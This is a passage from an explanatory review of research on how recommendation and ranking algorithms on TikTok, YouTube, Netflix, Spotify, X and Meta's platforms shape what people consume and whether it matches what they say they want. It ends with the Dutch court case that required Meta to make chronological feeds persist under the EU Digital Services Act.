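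Masood and colleagues also found that recommended videos had fewer likes over time, which they interpret as TikTok moving from popular videos to ones that suit the individual. But in two of the replication audit's four comparisons, the popularity of recommended videos fell by around 65 percent even for control accounts that treated every video alike, so falling popularity doesn't by itself show that a system has learned someone's interests.

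### Whether people would choose the same things anyway

A person's YouTube recommendations may contain far-right videos because the system promotes them or because the person keeps looking for them. To separate these explanations, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had four bots watch the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a simple rule, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar. The team did this for 125 viewing histories from a US panel and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels.

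On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist channels and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. The recommendations did not become more extreme as the bots kept following them.

In a second experiment, YouTube bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still included a few far-right videos after 90 videos. On TikTok, AutoLike's account kept getting pet videos for at least 50 videos after it stopped liking them. But that account had only stopped responding, whereas the YouTube bots had started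 watching something else.

This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 did not, on average, pull partisan viewers further towards the extreme. It doesn't show what people would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations, because their real histories formed while they were using recommendations. Real viewers also don't pick from the sidebar by a fixed rule. Someone who looks for the most partisan of 30 suggestions can end up watching partisan videos even if the average suggestion is moderate. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The histories covered only desktop use and came after YouTube's 2019 changes to reduce recommendations of borderline content.

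In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), Netflix researchers modeled the viewing of two million US users to estimate how much people's existing inclinations explain why they watch recommended titles. They compared how likely someone is to watch a title Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. The model attributes 51 percent of the difference to Netflix recommending titles to people who were already more likely to watch them, and 42 percent to recommendations having more effect on those people than on others. The remaining 7 percent is the effect that recommending the title would have on anyone.

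About half the difference would therefore exist without the recommendation. This estimate assumes that the remaining variation in recommendations is unrelated to tastes the model doesn't account for. In a separate randomised experiment, the model predicted fairly well which titles people would substitute for one another, which makes the estimate more credible but doesn't prove the assumption.

### When a company randomises personalisation

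Spotify tested personalised podcast recommendations for two weeks in spring 2019, on 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on the service (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*). All of them saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" on the app's Home screen. For one group, the shelf held ten podcasts that a model had chosen based mainly on their music listening. For the other, it held the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

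Personalisation increased podcast streams by 29 percent, from 0.077 to about 0.099 per user. Among people who played at least one podcast, it was associated with an 11.5 percent fall in individual diversity, measured by entropy. Entropy is zero when all of a person's listening falls into one category and rises as the listening spreads evenly over more categories. Personalisation may not have caused all of that fall, because it also drew in people who would otherwise have played nothing, and they may have had narrower interests.

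Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever group they were in. The entropy of their listening across categories fell by 0.07, about as much as if one in ten of them had switched from splitting their time equally between two categories to listening to only one. Even this may overstate the narrowing, because a podcast can have several category tags and the personalised recommendations may have had fewer tags each.

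Listeners also became about 6 percent less alike in the categories they played. This is the reverse of the diversity paradox, in which each person consumes a wider range of things but people become more alike in what they consume. Matching people to their apparent interests was enough to narrow what they played, even without a feedback loop. Spotify didn't update the recommendations during the experiment, and it hid the shelf once a person had played or followed a podcast.

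Netflix's results, by contrast, suggest that its recommendations increase variety. According to the model of Zielnicki and colleagues, replacing the current system with a list of the most popular titles would reduce engagement by 12 percent and make what people watch less diverse. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.6 million subscribers in early 2025. For 60 days, Netflix withheld all updates to its recommendation algorithms from a control group. The updates increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, while the most obscure titles gained very little.

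That experiment measured how viewing spread across the catalogue, so the range each subscriber watched could still have narrowed, as it did for the Spotify listeners. All three papers had company employees as co-authors, who had access to experiments that outsiders couldn't run but also had an interest in the outcome.

### Results by platform and baseline

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing feeds with different things.

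| Platform | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, single topics | An account with no stated interest | Far more of the topic that an account responds to |
| TikTok, whole feed | The same person's earlier days | Daily viewing concentrated but not increasingly so |
| YouTube, politics | What the same person went on to watch | Recommendations more moderate, especially for far-right viewers |
| Spotify, podcasts | Podcasts popular with similar people | A narrower range for each listener, and listeners less alike |
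| Netflix, titles | An older or simpler algorithm | Less viewing of the biggest hits |

Reinforcement is clearest on TikTok, where a few hundred consistent reactions can multiply a topic's share of the feed. The evidence that people's own choices drive what they watch is strongest for political videos on YouTube, and on Netflix users' existing inclination accounts for about half of the modelled difference. These findings may not apply to other platforms, because people on YouTube and Netflix usually pick a title from a page of options, whereas TikTok plays the next video unless the viewer swipes it away. Finding out whether people welcome the reinforcement requires asking them, as some audits of X have done.

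The exposure data can't show that anyone's tastes changed, because a feed can fill up with one topic while tastes stay fixed. To detect a change in taste, researchers would have to give people different feeds for a while, then offer everyone the same options and compare their choices.

Spotify's experiment came closest to this because it changed only the shelf on the Home screen. In the rest of the app, people given personalised shelves played 10 percent more podcasts than the other group, and those who played any there listened to a range about 3 percent narrower. Holtz and colleagues see this as a sign that recommendations may influence preferences. But someone who discovered a podcast on the shelf could later play the next episode from their library, and Spotify would count that as listening elsewhere even if their tastes hadn't changed.

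## Do ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

In 2023, Twitter users rated the tweets chosen by the ranked feed only slightly higher than the latest tweets from accounts they followed, and they rated its political tweets lower. Engagement can differ from preference because people often respond to posts they would rather not have seen. Someone who sees an insulting post about their home town may read the comments for five minutes and then write an angry reply. With the weights X published in August 2026, a predicted reply, angry or not, adds ten times as much to a post's score as an equally probable like.

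### How more watching can mean less benefit

People also act on impulses they would not endorse, such as finishing the potato chips at a party. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives this example and presents a mathematical model that treats each user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if it likes the item, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. The reflective self compares the app with other uses of the time. It decides whether to open the app, but once the app is open, it can leave only when the impulsive self has lost interest.

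A session in the model has two parts. At first the reflective self gains from each video. After each one there is a chance q that it still wants more, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Then the person would like to stop, but each video has a chance p of drawing them straight into the next. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, and they are worth nothing to the reflective self. If a wanted video is worth v and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W, then on average

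videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the viewer wants ten videos on average. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to stop watching.

| Chance that a video draws the viewer into the next (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 2 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
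| 90% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the viewer would gain 5 from the wanted videos on a visit and lose 9 from the others, so the viewer stops opening the app. A platform that measured only viewing would see it rise steadily until the viewer suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if p is the only thing a platform can change, the value that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit.

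Viewing could also rise from 10 videos to 14 because the app had found more videos that the viewer wanted. With p at zero, the net benefit would be 7 instead of 1, but the viewing figures would be identical. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how worthwhile their sessions were and comparing the answers with session length. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching.

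In the model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content appeals strongly to the impulsive self and all of it is about equally valuable. Some impulsive appeal may even be worth accepting, because the videos that are hardest to stop watching can also be the most enjoyable. But engagement can be a poor guide to benefit even when impulses play no part, for example when a user watches a long series of tutorials instead of one short video that would have answered the question.

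The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. It also assumes that people know how much a visit is worth to them on average. Nobody in the model keeps using an app that makes them worse off overall, so the model can't describe people who do.

### What Twitter users said about their own timelines

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets from each of 806 US Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025): the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown the person, and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants answered questions about all of the tweets in random order. Many took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of timelines.

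In the Knight First Amendment Institute's version of the paper, 62 percent of the ranked political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the chronological ones, and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38 percent. Ranked tweets also made readers feel angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, but slightly happier, by 0.12. These figures rely on the readers' own judgement of each tweet's tone, and labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

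For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. In their 2023 preprint, Milli and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The ranked tweets averaged 0.53 and the chronological ones 0.51. Among political tweets, the chronological ones scored higher, averaging 0.52 compared with 0.47 for the ranked ones.

These differences are small. The gap for political tweets is equivalent to about one tweet in 20 moving from "yes" to "indifferent". Even the ranked political tweets got far more yeses than nos, so the ranking was not filling timelines with tweets that people rejected. More strikingly, the ranked timeline was barely better than a list sorted by date at showing people what they said they wanted, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline.

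Engagement may not fully explain the difference between the timelines. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news outlet Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had artificially boosted Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data account by account and found that ranking gave more visibility to accounts that posted agitating content and to accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted. About 77 percent of the participants leaned left, so some of their dislike of the ranked political tweets may reflect who was prominent on Twitter that month.

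Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on people's answers, using the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of roughly 20 and breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the ranked one. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed removed tweets by the other political side, and hostility fell almost entirely because it removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed.

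A larger share of the political tweets was therefore agreeable to the reader. Engagement ranking had lowered that share. In the Knight Institute's version, tweets from the other side made up 16 percent of political tweets in the ranked timeline and 11 percent in the chronological one, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed.

A real platform might avoid this side effect. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards the other side fell too, and the feed no longer tilted further towards the reader's own side. A platform could also choose from far more tweets than the study's 20, half of which engagement ranking had already selected. People might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if the pool contained more of them.

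### Values, replies and political party

A larger mismatch appears when researchers compare feeds with people's values instead of their ratings of posts. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They compared each person's priorities among 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and conformity to rules, with the values that a language model detected in posts. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds, so the researchers could see which posts from followed accounts the ranking was more likely to promote.

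They then calculated how closely each person's ordering of the 19 values matched the ordering in the posts, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.30 for all posts from the accounts people followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that the ranking promoted, the average was −0.15. The ranking most strongly promoted posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and it demoted posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature.

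The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A preregistered replication found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. To look for an explanation, Epstein and colleagues examined what participants did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. The table shows how closely the values in the posts participants responded to matched their own.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
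|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to showed almost no match with those values. X gave predicted replies much more weight than predicted likes. A Democrat who argued with a post they disliked might therefore see more such posts and argue with those too, creating a feedback loop. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation fits their results but still needs a causal test.

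There is little direct evidence for this. The analysis of individual behaviour covers 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8 percent of those actions, about 65, were replies. The paper also appears to compare everyone with a single set of estimates of what X promotes. If so, the party gap shows that Democrats' values differ more from what X promotes in general, but it can't show that Democrats' replies changed their own feeds.

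*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) supports the idea of a general tilt. Right-leaning posts were more common in "For You" than in "Following" whatever the account's own leaning, which suggests that personalisation was not the cause. Toxic posts were 80 percent more common in "For You" for left-leaning accounts, with no clear difference between the two feeds for right-leaning ones. This difference matches the direction of Epstein and colleagues' party gap, but either a general tilt or a response to each account's behaviour could have produced it.

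Better support for the role of replies comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest reason people saw ragebait, meaning posts that provoke angry responses. He said that X had since given predicted replies a 15-fold boost on friends' posts and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that is right, much of the problem came from how X used one type of engagement, and the company could fix it without giving up engagement ranking.

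*How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, Stanford University's summary of the paper, overstates the finding. It reports that people respond more readily to posts they object to than to posts they find agreeable. In the paper, however, people liked and reposted agreeable posts more, and likes and reposts were far more common than replies.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Showing that a feed promotes hostile posts doesn't establish that those posts keep people using it. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 742 recruited participants, who installed a browser extension covering Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text from about half of them, chosen at random, without telling them.

 

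The software counted a post or comment as toxic if it predicted that at least three in ten people would call it rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. This removed 7 percent of the posts, comments and replies that the treated users would have seen.

A combined measure of use, including time, content viewed, reactions and clicks, fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. People spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9 percent drop, and saw 27 percent fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media. Their own writing became 30 percent less toxic on Facebook and 25 percent less toxic on Twitter.

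Hiding content doesn't always reduce engagement. When Facebook showed less borderline nudity to people who had been getting a lot of it, their interactions rose. Hiding toxic posts does seem to reduce engagement, and a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests this is partly because toxic posts make people curious. Those who saw more of them were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it.

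The same people also said how much money they would need to read similar posts again. They seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that reading it made them worse off, though this evidence is weak. Swearing did not raise the amount they wanted, and they found a post with swearing more entertaining than a similar post without it. Extra clicks can therefore come with either a bad experience or a good one.

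Hiding toxic posts may also do harm. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar extension, which hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations. Scores on the anxiety questionnaire rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points.

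Several features of the experiment make this result more credible. Some people in the control group had a similar amount of content hidden at random, and their mental health didn't change. The result was also similar during and outside the 2024 US election campaign. The analysis covers only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, but the filter didn't make people more likely to drop out.

Loneliness may be the reason, since it rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from public figures and organisations, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit. A filter that removes a friend's angry post also removes news of what the friend cares about. Loneliness as an explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers started asking about it only after the first group had finished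 the six weeks.

Nobody in the experiment chose the filter or knew what it did, so the result may not apply to people who ask for one. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them.

### Which preference counts?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that people's answers reveal what they really want and that their engagement is a mistake. The evidence from feeds doesn't establish this.

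When asked what they want, people may describe an ideal. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were less likely to choose recommendations based on what they ideally wanted than ones based on what they actually wanted, and they enjoyed them less. But they felt their time was better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Anyone who favours one kind of recommendation therefore has to account for either the lower enjoyment or the greater willingness to pay.

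Answers can also reflect a passing reaction. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet just after people had read it, so people may have said "no" out of irritation with bad news that they would later be glad to have known. People may also give socially desirable answers, since few like to tell a researcher that they enjoy watching strangers insult each other. The wish to look good can also affect behaviour that other people can see. A repost appears under the user's own name, which may partly explain why reposts matched people's values so well.

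Another difficulty is that people's values differ from their preferences about posts. Someone who cares deeply about nature may use X mainly for football. Someone else may care about nature and therefore reply to a politician who wants to drill in a national park. A language model could classify the politician's post as conflicting with this person's values, but the person might still want to see it and feel that replying was time well spent.

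Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by stated preference increased the tilt towards people's own political side. They contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, where engagement ranking favoured posts from people's own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference reduced this. Reflection therefore doesn't necessarily make people more open to others, and favouring their own political side may be partly a considered choice.

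Feeds ranked by the values users choose can be very different from feeds ranked by engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, the two rankings had almost no correlation. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds based on chosen values could become "value echo chambers".

A gap between what people say they want and what they do is a reason to investigate further. To help interpret it, researchers can ask people again a week later, when the irritation or the temptation has passed. They can also assign people to a chronological feed and measure how they fare, or let people choose between feeds and see whether they keep their choice. If someone deliberately switches feeds and still says they are content with the new one a month later, their behavior and their stated preference agree, although the default and the quality of the alternatives will have influenced the decision.

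## What happens when people choose a feed without personalised ranking?

In 2023, X users could choose between the default "For you" tab, which showed a ranked feed, and the "Following" tab, which showed a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used the two tabs to run an experiment without X's involvement. In July 2023 they recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

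Before the experiment, 76 percent of the participants used the ranked feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching ranking on and of switching it off. They compared people who had to switch with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
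|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

The engagement measure is self-reported use of X. Of those who stayed on the chronological feed, 23 percent said they now used X less than before, compared with 18 percent of those who moved to the ranked feed. Ranking therefore seems to increase use, but the effects of switching it on and off may not differ in size. The data are consistent with a rise of 0.03 to 0.25 when people switch ranking on, and with anything from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01 when they switch it off, so the true effect could be 0.1 in each direction.

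The two switches differed more clearly in their effects on political opinions. After seven weeks of ranking, 25 percent of people who had switched from the chronological feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who had stayed on it. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common, at 41 percent against 33 percent. Switching ranking off had no detectable effect on such opinions, although about three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

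Switching ranking off barely changed well-being. Judging by the published figures, any improvement was no more than about 0.03 standard deviations. This result is fairly firm, even though ranking changes usually have small effects on well-being. Someone who switches to X's chronological feed probably won't feel much better within two months.

Most people kept to their assigned feed. Among those who installed a browser extension, which let the researchers check directly, 89 percent complied. Among all participants, 85 percent said they complied always or most of the time. The table reports intention-to-treat effects, and Gauthier and colleagues got similar results when they estimated effects for compliers alone. But participants earned $2.50 for using the assigned feed and returning for the second survey, and they received two reminders, so their compliance doesn't show how many people would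 keep a chronological feed without being paid.

### Why the effects of ranking can outlast it

People who chose the chronological feed on X got more than twice as much news as in the ranked feed, and somewhat less from political activists. The extension saved the first 100 posts that each person would see in each feed. News outlets supplied 27 percent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 percent in the ranked one, while political activists supplied 22 percent and 27 percent. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, and conservative posts gained more from ranking than liberal ones did.

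Gauthier and colleagues trace the political asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed includes posts from accounts that a person doesn't follow yet. If the person follows some of them, posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, even after the person gives up the ranked feed.

Suppose the fitness viewer follows 50 accounts that post equally often, and five of them are about fitness. Fitness makes up 10 percent of the viewer's chronological feed. After a few months on the ranked feed, the viewer has followed another 20 fitness accounts. If the viewer now switches to the chronological feed, fitness will make up 25 of every 70 posts, or 36 percent. Lum and Lazovich demonstrated this problem in a simulation.

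About half the participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 12 percent of the people assigned to ranking followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The people assigned to ranking were also more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, their new follows would have raised conservative accounts' share of the posts they saw by 9 percentage points, a 60 percent increase. People who switched ranking off kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

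The evidence for this explanation has some gaps. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and only some of them had started on the chronological feed, so the 60 percent figure is imprecise. Switching ranking off also gave people more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, yet their opinions didn't move. The explanation therefore holds only if the accounts people find most engaging affect their opinions more than the overall mix does.

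People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also react differently to ranking. They were slightly older, better educated and heavier users of X. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same, but the researchers could not rule out unmeasured traits, such as a stronger desire for control. Another possibility is that people keep an opinion once they have formed it, whichever accounts they follow afterwards. Researchers could separate this from the effect of follows in a new experiment by switching off ranking for everyone and, for a random half, also removing the accounts they had found through it.

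A chronological feed stops ranking from choosing today's posts, but past ranking can still reinforce what a person does through the accounts it led them to follow. To undo that influence too, the person would have to go through the list and unfollow some of those accounts.

The X experiment also suggests a different reading of an older result. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that these users used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change.

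Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people lose the ranked feed, and losing it had no political effect on X either. These results don't establish that ranking has no political effect. No comparable experiment on Facebook or Instagram has tested what happens when people switch to a ranked feed, so it remains unclear whether X was unusual. The preferences of X's owner may have influenced its ranking in 2023, and a platform can change its ranking during a study without telling the researchers.

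Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit the explanation based on follows, since those people lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. This supports the explanation only loosely, because deactivation also removes much else.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

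Outside an experiment, a user's choice of feed lasts only as long as the platform keeps that choice in place. Three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act are relevant here, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025).

- Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to select and change their preferred one directly and easily, on the screen where the ordering happens.
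- Article 38 requires very large platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems.
- Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The usual name for such an interface is a dark pattern.

An option without profiling can be chronological, but a list of the most popular videos, the same for everyone, would presumably qualify too. This matters for short videos, because a list of the latest uploads from followed accounts might soon run out.

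The articles don't specify how long a choice must last. In *Ineffective by design*, the legal researcher Matteo Fabbri notes that the European Commission, the main enforcer of the Act against very large platforms, has not officially interpreted this part of Article 27. A Dutch court therefore had to decide whether a platform may discard a user's choice.

### How Facebook and Instagram treated the choice

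Meta has offered chronological feeds on both platforms since March 2022. In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued the company, arguing that people could barely find these feeds and couldn't keep them selected. On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court largely agreed. The CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* describes the court's findings screen by screen.

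| Screen | Where users found the option without profiling | Direct and easy enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and website | In a menu beside "For You" | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android | Behind the Instagram logo | No |
| Instagram Reels (short videos) | Behind a logo or label, or after a swipe | No |
| Facebook home | In a separate menu, two steps away | No |
| Facebook Reels | Nowhere | No |
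| Comments on both platforms | In a menu on the same screen | Yes |

Meta pointed to a search page for Facebook Reels, but the court held that searching for videos is no substitute for a feed that recommends them without profiling.

Even when people found the option, the ranked feed returned after they closed and reopened the app, and it could also return when they moved to another section. According to Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het centraal register voor collectieve acties* (2025), an extract from its summons, the sort order for comments reset even more often. Someone who sorted the comments under one post by date had to do so again under the next.

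The chronological feed also lacked direct messages and recent activity. Users had to return to the ranked feed for these, and a prominent arrow led them back there. Bits of Freedom (2025), the claimant, says Meta steered users this way for advertising revenue, since the ranked feed can carry more advertisements based on people's interests and behaviour. The case didn't depend on proving that motive.

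The court reasoned that users who select a feed without profiling have probably thought about it, because the selection takes a deliberate action. Opening another section of the app doesn't express a wish to reverse that decision. If the app resets the feed anyway, users have to keep making the same choice during ordinary use. The court found it plausible that this causes choice fatigue, meaning that people tire of repeating the decision, and it concluded that the resets were a dark pattern under Article 25. It also held that a choice that doesn't last is incompatible with the right in Article 27 to select a preferred option.

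This was a legal judgement about a plausible effect, so the court did not need to measure how many people had given up. Nor was measurement needed for a smaller point that Bits of Freedom lost on appeal. On the iPhone, the only sign that Instagram had another feed was a small downward arrow beside "For You". Bits of Freedom considered the arrow too obscure, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) found it clear enough because it is a common symbol for a menu. Testing the arrow with users might have supported either side.

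No court has decided whether Meta may remove functions from the chronological feed. Fabbri writes that the district court agreed with Bits of Freedom's arguments, including its objection to removing functions, but DLA Piper explains that the court did not decide this issue because the group had attached no specific demand to it. The appeal court set the issue aside for the same reason. A platform could therefore remember a person's choice of feed and still make that feed inconvenient enough to drive them away from it.

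### What the court ordered and what Meta did

The district court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last and to put the option directly on the screens that lacked it. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it did not fully comply, up to €5 million. The court refused some other requests, including one for labels telling people that a feed was "Profiled".

Meta objected to the deadline, telling the court that such radical changes would take at least six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should end with the Dutch parliamentary elections of 29 October, because the matter would no longer be urgent after that. Fabbri calls these arguments inconsistent. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but if the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to change anything.

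Meta had more success when it asked the appeal court for extra time. It said the changes affected the core of its systems, needed privacy, security and other testing, and required approval from Apple and Google. It now expected to finish by 31 January 2026. Bits of Freedom replied that a temporary fix would be quicker. On 28 October, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) judged that a temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks, and suspended the order until 31 December. The election that had made the case urgent took place the next day, without the changes in place.

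Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026) reported in January 2026 that Dutch users could now choose a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow, and that the apps would save the choice. Meta said most users got these changes on 6 January, three months after the ruling. It had first claimed to need at least six months.

About 4 percent of users still had the old interface, and Meta expected them to wait until mid-March while it dealt with bugs. Bits of Freedom had put Facebook's Dutch users at 9.9 million and Instagram's at 8.2 million. If the delay affected 4 percent of users on each platform, that was roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram.

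One working day before the appeal hearing, according to Bits of Freedom, Meta withdrew all its objections to the finding that it had broken the law. It told the court that it still disagreed and would argue the point in full proceedings. The appeal was then mainly about urgency and the deadline. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because it considered the old limit too weak an incentive for a company with Meta's finances. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new limit after 100 days instead of 50.

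A Meta spokesperson said the company was confident it complied with the Act, according to Toby Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*. Meta's broader objection is that the case belongs with the European Commission. In a statement published by PYMNTS, it argued that such proceedings threaten the EU's digital single market and its common rules. This argument has some merit, since the orders cover only the Netherlands and give users elsewhere in the EU no right to the same changes. If courts in several countries each specified their own interface, Meta would have to maintain several versions.

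In an interview with Jahangir (2025), *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*, Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom answers this objection by saying that national courts, national regulators and the Commission can all enforce the Act, and that none of them takes precedence. Before going to court, the group and other organisations complained in April 2025 to the Irish regulator, which oversees Meta, according to Golunova (2025) in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*. When the Dutch government fell and an election approached, Bits of Freedom decided that it couldn't wait for a European decision.

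Checking whether Meta had complied with the court's orders took months of testing. The main difficulty, Zenger writes in Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026), was that Meta introduces changes in stages and often shows different groups of users different versions of a screen to see which works best. When a tester saw the wrong interface, the cause could have been the staged launch, an experiment, a bug or a failure to obey the court. Bits of Freedom concluded that Meta now appeared to follow all the orders, though it was still disputing whether Meta had done so on time.

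By then Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reassess the facts. The case was still pending in late August and seems to have remained undecided in early December. Fabbri expects a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how the rest of the EU interprets Articles 27 and 38, while a ruling for Meta might allow it to bring back the old feeds. For now, the finding that resetting feeds breaks the law comes from a fast-track case, and no higher court has examined Meta's objections to it.

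### How many people keep a feed without profiling

The changes in the Netherlands should make it possible to learn how many people want a chronological feed when the app remembers their choice, but Meta doesn't appear to have published a figure. Neither the appeal judgment nor Bits of Freedom's account of its tests gives one. Fabbri, writing months after the changes, still treats whether people will use their new control as an open question. The Commission also lacked good data, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research on, among other things, how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

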